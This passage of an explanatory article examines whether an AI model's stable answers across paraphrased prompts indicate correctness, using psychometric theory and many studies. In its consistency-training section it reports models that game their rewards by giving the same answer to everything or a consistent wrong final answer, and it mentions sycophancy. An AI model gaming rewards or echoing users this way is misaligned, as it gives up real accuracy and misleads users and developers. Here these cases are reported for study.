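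Some paraphrases may keep a problem's meaning but be harder to follow, as might happen when several sentences are squeezed into one line. The published averages can't separate this effect from a small advantage from remembering the original wording. Applying the same paraphrasing process to newly written problems could separate them, because no model could remember the original wording and any fall in accuracy would have to come from the paraphrases. If people could still solve the paraphrased problems and get the keyed answers, the fall would probably be due to harder phrasing rather than flawed meaning.

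### Too close and too far apart

Rewordings that stay too close to the original make agreement look better than it is. *Grammatical Redundancy in Scales* warns of this problem in questionnaires, where even a very short scale can easily reach the usual reliability cutoffs if its items have nearly identical wording. *Extending the Technology Acceptance Model*, a survey of nursing and midwifery students in Ghana, reports reliabilities between 0.952 and 0.967 for four of its scales, which it attributes partly to items that closely paraphrase one another.

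*Development and Validation of a New Measure of Work Annoyance* accepts such repetition for a narrow trait, such as angry hostility, but not for a broad one, such as neuroticism. A single fact is the narrowest kind of target, so the prompts in a paraphrase check can repeat the same content. They still have to sample the range of wordings people might use. Five prompts that differ by one synonym cover very little of that range, so their agreement is closer to agreement across repeated samples of one prompt than to stability across paraphrases.

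Rewordings that change the meaning make a model that answers every version correctly appear unstable. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked models for one-word answers to opinion questions. One original question was whether higher education should be provided at no cost to students, and one of its paraphrases was whether governments should eliminate university tuition fees. Someone could consistently support eliminating tuition fees and still expect students to pay for books and housing. A single reviewer checked all 1,000 paraphrases and adjusted about 7% of them.

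Paraphrasing can also change a test item in subtler ways. In an example from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a question asks which two terms describe weather. The answer option "wind direction and amount of erosion" was reworded as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows", which has the same content but no longer consists of two terms. An ambiguous original causes a similar problem, since each paraphrase may reflect a different reading.

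Some studies count much larger changes as preserving meaning. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used seven versions of each problem, including a dialogue, a table of answer options and a Chinese translation. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-8B chose the correct option under two versions and the same wrong option under three. The other two versions gave no readable answer. If unreadable answers count as disagreements, 4 of the 21 pairs match, an agreement of 0.19. Among the five readable answers, 4 of 10 pairs match, an agreement of 0.40. The lower figure also reflects how well the model handles unusual formats and Chinese, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to phrasing alone.

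Faghih and colleagues describe their results as conservative lower bounds on instability, because real users vary their wording more than the filtered paraphrases do. That is plausible for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, where reviewers found few flaws in the paraphrases. For strong models on GSM8K, flawed paraphrases may have raised the measured instability more than the narrow range of wordings lowered it.

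### Testing a set of wordings for equal difficulty

The five Rosalía prompts use sentence patterns that also work for other artists, so the user can test the patterns on EPs whose titles are known. The model should answer every pattern for every EP, as in the design where one group takes both forms. If each prompt is given in a fresh context, the order doesn't matter.

Suppose the user tries two of the patterns on 400 EPs. The model gets 20 titles right only under the first pattern and 16 only under the second, and the other 364 get the same grade under both. The first pattern is easier by 4/400, or one percentage point, with a standard error of about √(20 + 16)/400, or 1.5 points.

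An ordinary significance test would find no difference here, but that wouldn't show that the patterns are equally difficult, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. An equivalence test is more suitable. The tester decides in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then checks whether the whole confidence interval, usually 90%, lies within that margin. In this example the interval runs from −1.5 to 3.5 points, so the patterns fail with a margin of three points. With 1,600 EPs and the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.2 to 2.2 points, and the patterns would pass.

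*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used this method to check three blocks of a personal values questionnaire that were meant to serve as parallel forms. In a preliminary study with 100 people, all 24 comparisons passed with a margin of half a point on the response scale. The largest gap between two blocks was 0.37 points, so a stricter margin could have given a different result. Testers should base the margin on the size of the effect they want to detect.

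When a model paraphrases each question separately, the paraphrases share no pattern that the tester can compare across questions. The tester can sort them at random into forms, with one wording of each question per form. Liao and Livingston (2008), in *Examining an Alternative to Score Equating*, did something similar with items from English listening and reading tests, assigning them to forms at random within groups of similar content and predicted difficulty. Random assignment makes the reworded forms equally difficult on average, but it doesn't make them as easy as the original, so the tester should either treat the original as a separate form or leave it out of the comparison.

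Equal averages can hide bad wordings of individual questions, and a panel of models can help find them. Bao and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty as the share of a panel of eight models that get it wrong. A tester can calculate the same share for each wording. If seven of the eight models answer each of four wordings correctly but only one answers the fifth correctly, the fifth probably has a flaw, and a person should read it. The panel is only a rough guide to how hard people would find a question, since its difficulty estimates correlated 0.35 and 0.54 with human-derived ones on two sets of mathematics problems.

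The panel should not include the model under test, and screening should finish before that model answers. Otherwise the tester may discard the wordings that the model answers inconsistently, and its answers to the remaining wordings will agree because of that selection.

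## Whether errors are independent across paraphrases

Parallel forms must have uncorrelated errors. A paraphrase check depends heavily on the same condition, because the user treats matching answers to five paraphrases as five pieces of evidence. If a model that gets one wording wrong is bound to make the same mistake on the rest, the other four answers add no evidence.

### Mr. Brown and the fresh context

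Psychometricians explain independent errors with a thought experiment that Lord and Novick took from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks him again. Mr. Brown is unsure, so his answers vary, and the proportion that are favourable over many rounds is his true score.

Test theory depends on the brainwashing because its idea of error comes from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a planet's position many times can expect accidental errors to cancel out, since one measurement does not affect the next. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, point out that this reasoning fails for people, who learn, get tired and become familiar with the test. Borsboom thinks one could call the brainwashing either a brilliant solution or an evasion. Classical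 test theory is hardly about Mr. Brown himself, and uses his imaginary answers only to define population quantities such as reliability.

A tester can come close to carrying out the experiment with a language model, because answering a question does not normally change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and a fresh context contains no trace of earlier answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 models answer each of 529 questions about 350 times, which no examiner could do with a person.

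The experiment still needs a separate conversation for each question, because otherwise the model's earlier answers can influence later ones. Some services also store replies and return them when the same prompt is repeated, so ten requests may produce only one new answer. A provider may also replace the model without notice. Lin warns that GPT-4 in March may respond differently from GPT-4 in September, in which case the tester has questioned two different models.

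Repeating the same prompt ten times gives no more information than running it once if the software uses deterministic decoding, which turns off random sampling and always picks the most probable next piece of text. Suppose that, with sampling on, a model names the right title in 55% of runs and one wrong title, starting with a different word, in the other 45%. With sampling off, it names the right title every time, just like a model that would have named it in 99% of runs. If the percentages were reversed, it would name the wrong title every time.

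### Independent runs with the same mistake

Mr. Brown can't be wrong about whether he favours the United Nations, because the question is about his own opinion. Suppose the interviewer instead asks when the United Nations was founded, and Mr. Brown learned at school that it was 1944 instead of 1945. Washing his brain removes his memory of the interview but leaves what he learned at school, so he answers 1944 every time. His answers are independent in the sense that none of them influences another, but they all contain the same mistake.

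A model processes every wording of a question with the same weights, trained on the same data. If it has learned a false title, it can repeat that title for each wording, even if every run has a fresh context.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured both kinds of independence. They asked for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. They expressed errors in powers of ten, so a tenfold overestimate has an error of 1. They then split each error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder specific to the answer.

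The remainders for answers to the same question were practically uncorrelated, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.03 once differences between batches of runs had been removed. The runs were therefore about as independent as the brainwashing thought experiment requires. Across questions, however, the full errors of two answers from the same model had a median correlation of 0.906, because both included the model's average error on the question. Combining thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

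Faulty answer keys could also produce such a correlation, because every answer to the question would appear wrong in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible key errors, but removing them changed the results little. A more serious limitation is that the models were fairly small (at most 72 billion parameters) and did not reason at length before answering. The correlation may be lower for current frontier models.

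More randomness did not help much either. In four of the models, raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers about four times as spread out but changed the error of ten combined answers by at most about 1%.

People show a milder version of this pattern, which psychologists call the crowd within. Averaging several guesses by one person helps less than averaging guesses by different people, but the benefit grows if the person reconsiders the question from a different premise. A paraphrase might have a similar effect by leading the model to approach the question differently.

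Evidence that errors are independent across paraphrases is weak so far. In the Fermi study, some models received two versions of the instructions, and differences between the resulting batches of runs accounted for at most 11% of the variance in errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested a stronger change on competition mathematics, giving each attempt its own strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. This did not improve majority voting. A paraphrase usually changes the prompt less than a new strategy does, so it seems unlikely to do much better, although the results could differ for factual questions.

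### Classical results that need uncorrelated errors

A psychometrician could object that a mistake that recurs under every wording is part of the true score, not an error in the classical sense. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* notes that one can always define true scores so that the remaining errors are uncorrelated. The classical formulas then work, but they describe how the model tends to answer, not whether its answers are true. If the tester defines error more broadly, for example as any departure from the truth, the errors are correlated and the formulas can fail.

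*The Importance of the Assumption of Uncorrelated Errors in Psychometric Theory* (Raykov, Marcoulides and Patelis, 2015) lists the results that depend on errors being uncorrelated, including the properties of parallel tests, the Spearman-Brown formula, the correction for attenuation and the ceiling that reliability puts on validity.

If the errors on two forms are positively correlated, the correlation between the forms overstates their reliability. Suppose each form has a true-score variance of 80 and an error variance of 20, which gives a reliability of 0.80. If the errors correlate 0.5, perhaps because both forms were given in one conversation and a misreading carried over, the covariance of the errors is 10 and the forms correlate (80 + 10)/100 = 0.90.

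The Spearman-Brown formula uses the correlation of 0.90 between the two forms to predict a reliability of 0.95 for the forms combined. The combined true scores have a variance of 320, but the errors have a covariance of 10, so the combined errors have a variance of 20 + 20 + 2 × 10 = 60. The actual reliability is 320/380, or 0.84.

*Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* found the same kind of inflation in a simulation. Estimating people's scores from two sessions jointly, instead of separately, made the errors correlate, so the correlation between the two sessions' estimates was higher than the correlation between the true values.

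The validity ceiling does not hold when the test and the criterion share errors. A test with a reliability of 0.36 should correlate at most 0.60 with any criterion. But 64% of the variance in its scores is error, so a criterion made up only of that error would correlate √0.64 = 0.80 with the test. Something similar can happen when a developer grades a model's answers against a key that the same model wrote. The key contains the same mistakes as the answers, so the answers match the key better than they match the facts.

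The correction for attenuation fails for the same reason. It assumes that random error always makes an observed correlation smaller. Shared error can make the correlation larger, and dividing by the reliabilities then inflates it further.

### How many witnesses ten wordings are worth

If ten witnesses all heard a story from the same person, their agreement is little more evidence than one account. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent witnesses, which here would be only slightly above one.

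Suppose each of n answers has an error with variance V, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

V × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors were independent, averaging m answers would give a variance of V/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, ten wordings provide as much evidence as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent wordings. As the number of wordings grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so it would never exceed about 1.7. For the five Rosalía prompts, it would be about 1.5.

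The 0.6 is an illustration, because none of the studies below measured the correlation across paraphrases of factual questions. They applied the same formula to related cases. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for online products. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten open-weight models as judges.

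| Study | Answers combined | Number | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Runs of one model | 30 | 1.1 |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* | Ratings by one model | 10 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | Judge configurations with various models and prompts | 21 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Different judges | 10 | 3.5 |

In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so changing the prompt added less independent evidence than changing the family. If the 0.53 correlation also held for paraphrases put to one model, any number of paraphrases would provide at most as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that errors remained correlated across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

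Ignoring the correlation can change a study's conclusion. In an example from the same paper, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. A test that treated all the votes as independent gave z = 2.03, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. A test that treated each pair as one observation gave z = 1.52, which is below that threshold.

The effective number does not contradict the Spearman-Brown formula, because the two calculations use different correlations. The formula implies that adding wordings gives an ever more precise estimate of the model's own tendency. Suppose a model dates records, and each answer is the sum of the correct year, a recurring error specific to the question, and an error specific to the wording. These three components are uncorrelated and have variances of 80, 12 and 8, respectively.

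The answers under two wordings correlate at (80 + 12)/100 = 0.92 across questions, which is the reliability of one wording. The errors under two wordings correlate at 12/(12 + 8) = 0.60.

| Wordings averaged | Reliability of the average | Variance of its error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 13.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

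Reliability approaches 1 with more wordings because the recurring error counts as part of the true score, but the error variance never drops below 12. Ten wordings reduce the typical error from 4.5 years to 3.6, and unlimited wordings would reduce it only to 3.5. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that, with randomly chosen items, reliability approaches 1 even if the items measure several different things, so high reliability after many wordings is almost guaranteed.

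The effective number is only a rough guide for titles, because titles can't be averaged. The chance of matching answers can be calculated directly. The model that picks among ten equally likely titles gives five matching answers once in 10,000 trials. Suppose instead that a model has learned a wrong title for 60% of the questions whose answers it doesn't know, and repeats that title under every wording. The chance of five matching answers on a question it doesn't know is then at least 60%, and using fifty wordings would not bring it below 60%.

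### Habits that keep an answer stable

An answer can stay the same across paraphrases because the model has learned a falsehood about the fact in question, or because of a habit that would produce the same answer whatever the fact was. Psychologists call such habits response sets when they occur in people.

Some people who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question favour a particular position. Language models can do this too, and Lin attributes their preference for the first or last options to how they process position, not to the content of the options. If every paraphrase lists four options in the same order, a model that always picks the first will give the same answer to every wording of a question, but it will be right on only about a quarter of questions if the correct options are in random positions. Shuffling the options between wordings reveals this preference, because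 the model's answer then changes with the order.

Another response set is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Lin cites models that agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on nine tasks in English, German and Polish and found that they tended to answer "no", whether this meant agreeing or disagreeing. The two findings may differ because of the models or the question formats, but a fixed bias in either direction makes answers stable. A model that tends to answer "no" will probably reject a suggested title under all five wordings, making the same error five times if the title is correct.

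Questionnaire writers deal with acquiescence by wording some items in the opposite direction, so that a consistent person has to agree with some and disagree with others. A tester can likewise ask whether a title is correct and then whether it is incorrect. The second question is not a paraphrase of the first, since the right answer changes, so a set made up only of paraphrases can't detect a habit of agreeing.

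A related problem is sycophancy, in which a model adapts its answer to the user's stated beliefs. For example, a user might mention the title they have in mind and ask the model to confirm it. If every paraphrase keeps this hint, the answers may match because the model is repeating the user's belief each time.

A model that has memorised a phrasing is much like a student who remembers an answer from the first form of a test. Lin discusses a study in which GPT-3.5's scores on a personality questionnaire varied less across thousands of prompt variations than the scores of human samples did. The model may have had a stable personality profile, but familiar questionnaire items may also have triggered the same associations each time. Lin notes that such coherence can disappear when the wording is different enough from the familiar version. Similarly, paraphrases of a well-known trivia question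 could all trigger the same popular wrong answer if they stay close enough to the original wording.

Training can also make a model less willing to admit that it doesn't know, much as examiners turn blanks into guesses when they tell students to answer every question. According to Lin, models trained never to be evasive give plausible wrong answers where they might have expressed uncertainty, and these answers vary less with the prompt. This leaves less hesitation for a paraphrase check to detect.

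### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model directly to give the same answer to every paraphrase. Several experiments since 2025 have done this and measured accuracy as well.

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied MedGemma-4B, a small model that answers questions about medical images. On 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, the model changed its answer between two wordings in 14.6% of cases. They first trained it only to give the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" under both wordings. The model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which made it almost perfectly consistent but reduced its accuracy to chance.

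They then added a term that rewarded correct answers, which required an answer key. The rate of changed answers fell to 4.4%, but accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference well within what chance could produce. The model changed its answer on 16 fewer questions and got three fewer right. On a second dataset, changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The training clearly made the model's answers more stable, but there is little sign that it improved the model's knowledge of X-rays.

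*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studied models that look up documents before they answer. Its method rewards an answer for resembling the answers to other paraphrases of the same question. The study trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on trivia questions with different rewards. Consistency below is the share of information that agreed across paraphrases, as judged by another model.

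| Reward | Exactly correct answers | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across paraphrases only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding only agreement produced a more consistent but less accurate model than rewarding only correctness. Rewarding both produced the most consistent and most accurate model, so the two goals are compatible when an answer key is available.

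The study also trained Llama 3.1 8B without an answer key on questions that need longer answers. On one dataset, consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and accuracy, as judged by a model, rose from 74% to 78%. On another, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model helped prevent the kind of collapse seen in MedGemma. Consistency training does not have to reduce accuracy, but consistency improved more than accuracy on both datasets.

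Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer has similar effects. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. If the most likely answer is usually right, accuracy improves at first. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the most likely answer is wrong, training rewards it and withholds the reward from correct answers, so the mistake becomes more frequent.

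Long training can make the problem worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy peaked and then collapsed as the model began to give nearly the same final answer to every question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that learned to put an incorrect but consistent answer in the place reserved for the final result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews safeguards against this, including comparing answers across related questions and using a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. It concludes that even with these safeguards, agreement does not independently guarantee correctness.

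Training that improves accuracy can still make a paraphrase check less useful. Suppose that for 70% of the questions in a set, a model gives the right answer under 90% of wordings. For the other 30%, it gives one particular wrong answer under half the wordings, the right answer under a tenth, and various other answers under the rest. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. If five wordings of each question are drawn independently, all five answers match on 59% of the first group and about 3% of the second. About 98% of these unanimous answers are correct.

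Now suppose that training makes the model give its most common answer every time. Accuracy rises to 70%, because the model no longer slips on questions it knows. But every set of five answers is now unanimous, so only 70% of unanimous answers are correct. A user who was still 98% confident in unanimous answers, based on the old model's record, would be badly overconfident.

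## How often stable answers are wrong

How far a user should trust a stable answer depends on how often the model's right answers are stable and how often its wrong answers are. The consistency training in the last example hurt the user because it made wrong answers as stable as right ones. The rates of answer change that Faghih and colleagues measured combine right and wrong answers, so a user can't tell from them how far to trust a stable answer.

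### How stability should change belief

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in five wordings, and its most common answer is right on 70 of them. Its five answers match on 90% of the questions it gets right and on 40% of those it gets wrong.

| | Stable | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Before checking, the user had reason to be 70% confident in an answer. Stability raises this to 84%, since 63 of the 75 stable answers are right, and instability lowers it to 28%, since 7 of the 25 unstable answers are right.

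The same update is simpler in odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

Odds after = odds before × (share of right answers that are stable / share of wrong answers that are stable)

Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 70/30, or 2.33. Right answers are stable 90% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time, a ratio of 2.25. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 5.25 for a stable answer, which is again a probability of 84%. If wrong answers were also stable 90% of the time, the ratio would be 1, and 63 of the 90 stable answers would be right. That is 70%, the same as before the check.

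The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If the model gets only 20 of 100 harder questions right and the two rates stay the same, it will give 18 stable right answers and 32 stable wrong ones. A stable answer is then right only 36% of the time, even though stability is as strong evidence as before.

### Reworded exam questions

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, published the counts needed for this calculation for two models, GPT-5.5 (2026) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). They took 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. Three were multiple-choice exams, and the fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways and wrote three variants for each way. The ten ways included paraphrasing, reordering the options, adding irrelevant text and translating the question, so the study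 measured stability across a broader range of alternate versions than paraphrases alone.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 |

Right answers were stable 93% of the time and wrong answers 60% of the time, so a right answer was about 1.5 times as likely to be stable as a wrong one. Keeping only the stable answers would have cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

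About 60% of the wrong answers were stable, so a stability check would miss them. Only about 6% of the stable answers were wrong. This second figure, which is easily confused with the first, is the one a user needs when deciding whether to believe an answer that has passed the check.

Instability was much stronger evidence that an answer was wrong than stability was that it was right. Wrong answers were more than five times as likely as right ones to be unstable, and only 66% of unstable answers were right.

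The share of errors that were stable also depended heavily on the dataset. It was 48% on the easier of the two analyst exams, 58% on the harder one, 60% on an exam for market technicians and 83% on FinQA. The published figures imply error rates between 8% and 9% on all four, so a tester could not have predicted these differences from accuracy. Stable errors were about as common under paraphrasing as under the other alterations, making up 5.3% of GPT-5.5's results and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's, compared with 5.2% overall.

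Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors are not borderline cases, because raising the threshold for stability from 0.5 to 1 only reduced stable errors from 7.2% to 5.05% of all results. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Their score for multiple-choice questions compares four answers, the original and three variants. A three-to-one split scores 0.59, and no score falls between that and 1, so every threshold above 0.59 requires all four answers to match. The large number of results is also a little misleading, since they all come from 800 questions.

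### Paraphrases compared with repeated samples

Wu and colleagues tested how well agreement across paraphrases predicts correctness within each of 16 models, and compared it with agreement across repeated samples of the original prompt. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The figures below are averages over the models.

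| Benchmark | Task | Paraphrases | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FActScore | Long factual texts | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | High-school statistics | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Agreement across paraphrases was a fairly good sign that an answer was correct in arithmetic, but it was nearly useless for statistics questions. It was slightly worse than repeated sampling on all six benchmarks, which Wu and colleagues blame on paraphrases that change the meaning of the question. Paraphrasing is also more work than running the same prompt again.

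On SimpleQA, which contains the Rosalía question, agreement across wordings ranked answers reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.77, but was misleading as a probability. The average gap between agreement and accuracy was 41 percentage points. A user who took agreement across all five wordings as near certainty would be badly wrong on this benchmark, because the models answer so few of its questions correctly.

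Kissling and colleagues also found that, for models of up to 12 billion parameters, the share of five wordings that produced the same answer was a poor estimate of the chance that the answer was right. Weighting each matching answer by the probability the model assigned to it gave a better estimate for every model they tested. Users of chat products usually can't see those probabilities, so they can't apply this weighting.

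Much of the link between stability and correctness may come from easy questions, which models tend to answer both correctly and consistently. Bao and colleagues found that a model's answers varied more across seven rewordings of a problem when more of the other models got it wrong. The correlations averaged 0.53 and 0.56 on two sets of mathematics problems, and were still 0.42 and 0.55 when only problems the model had answered correctly were included. If stability is partly a sign that a question is easy, it should add less information when the user already knows the question is obscure.

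Studies also differ in which answer they grade. One problem in the same paper gives √(x + 2) = 2 and asks for (x + 2)². Qwen3-8B (2025) chose the wrong option under the original wording and the correct one under all seven rewordings. Bao and colleagues grade the answer to the original wording and measure consistency on the rewordings, so they classify this result as incorrect and consistent, even though the majority answer was correct.

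### Why a correlation across models says little about one answer

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* measured paraphrase stability in 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, a model gave the same answer to the original wording and all five paraphrases for 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. A model rarely gave three or more different answers to the same question.

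The study compared each model's accuracy on a benchmark with its share of stable questions. Among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.79. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the more stable ones tended to be less accurate.

Models that ignored the question probably account for much of the negative figure. The six weakest, which include BLOOM 560M (2022) and Falcon 7B (2023), had almost identical accuracies on every benchmark, such as 22% on one and 27% on another. Models trained so differently are unlikely to get the same figures unless they all pick the same option number every time. The paraphrases kept the options in the same order, so picking the same number made right and wrong answers equally stable, and these models' stability was no evidence that an answer was correct.

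The 0.79 is more encouraging, but it comes from comparing different models. A user with one model wants to compare that model's stable answers with its unstable ones. The invented figures below show that these two comparisons can give different results. In the fourth column, each model's right answers are stable 90% of the time and its wrong answers 40% of the time. In the fifth, right and wrong answers are equally stable within each model.

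| Model | Accuracy | Stable answers | Stable answers that are right, if wrong answers are less stable | Stable answers that are right, if all answers are equally stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 69% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 75% | 84% | 70% |
| C | 90% | 85% | 95% | 90% |

The correlation between accuracy and stability across the three models is 1 in both cases, because the second and third columns are the same. But a stable answer gives a user of model B 14 percentage points more confidence in the first case and none in the second. A correlation across models can help someone choose a model, but to judge an answer, the user needs the two rates for the model that gave it.

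The correlation between consistency and accuracy across models can also be negative among strong models. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). They asked each model to produce something with a given property, such as a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is "none of the above", and then had the same model judge or solve what it had produced. The more consistent models also repeated more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had identified in a separate dataset. Ten models is a small sample, and this kind of consistency is less like a paraphrase check than the others in this section. The result also compares different models, so it doesn't imply that a given model's consistent answers are more often wrong than its inconsistent ones, just as the 0.79 doesn't imply the opposite.

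### Repeated samples of hard questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) made the comparison within each model, using repeat-sampling agreement. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course put questions to the GPT-4.1 family (April 2025) and drew 50 samples each time, 265,000 in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

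For each combination of model, prompt and benchmark, Ding correlated the share of samples giving the most common answer with whether that answer was right. All twelve correlations were positive, and they were higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). One would expect this difference if some wrong answers are guesses, since guesses rarely coincide among AIME's thousand possible answers but often do among GPQA's four options.

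The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the weakest correlation on both benchmarks. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below the 52% error rate across all its GPQA results. By these figures, about 83% of its right answers and 71% of its wrong answers reached at least 80% agreement.

Prompting the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy from 52% to 58% overall and from 61% to 72% at high agreement.

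The course members wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version, which makes the data noisier than in a controlled experiment. Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions and a single prompt and again found that GPT-4.1 answered more consistently than GPT-4.1 mini at the same accuracy. The variety of prompts also helped show that some errors persisted under different instructions. For 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every course member who tried them, though a few of these questions may have faulty answer keys.

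Reordering the options also changed the models' answers. Ding tested 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for only 35%.

### Larger models and models that reason

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether stable errors become rarer in larger models, using trivia and science questions and nine models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families (2024). They also measured repeat-sampling agreement, counting an error as stable only if all 15 random samples had the same meaning as the answer the model gave with random sampling switched off. Unstable errors became much rarer as the models grew, but stable errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

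An invented example shows how this affects a stability check. Suppose a small model gets 50 of 100 questions right, 40 of them stably, and makes 20 stable and 30 unstable errors. A large model gets 75 right, 70 of them stably, and makes 20 stable and 5 unstable errors. A stable answer from the small model is right 67% of the time, 17 points above the model's accuracy. A stable answer from the large model is right 78% of the time, only 3 points above its accuracy. The large model's stable answers are more trustworthy than the small model's because the large model is more accurate overall, not because stability is better evidence that its answers are right.

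Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, a widely used error detector that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across those groups. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on unstable errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on stable errors, which is about chance level or worse.

This failure follows almost entirely from the definition of a stable error. The researchers selected these errors because all the samples matched, so a detector that looks for mismatches had no mismatches to detect. Some right answers did vary between samples, and the detector rated those as more suspicious than the stable errors, which can push its score below 0.5. The more important finding is that stable errors persist in larger models. A detector that scores 0.9 on unstable errors and 0.5 on stable ones scores 0.74 overall when 40% of errors are stable, but only 0.58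 when 80% are.

Those models answered directly, whereas many newer ones reason at length first. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models (2025) to isolate the effect of reasoning. These models can run with reasoning on or off without changing their weights. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match.

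This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five benchmarks. On GPQA, for example, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, which suggests that the difference does not arise only because a reasoning model's errors fall on harder problems.

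Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model's errors are harder to detect by checking whether its samples agree, but they are less common.

### Identical symbols on one chart

The clearest case of stable but wrong answers comes from an eye test. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed four chat products charts with 61 copies of the letter E and asked which way each E pointed. On four of the charts, all the letters pointed the same way, so a consistent model should give 61 identical answers. Agreement among those answers is closest to internal consistency.

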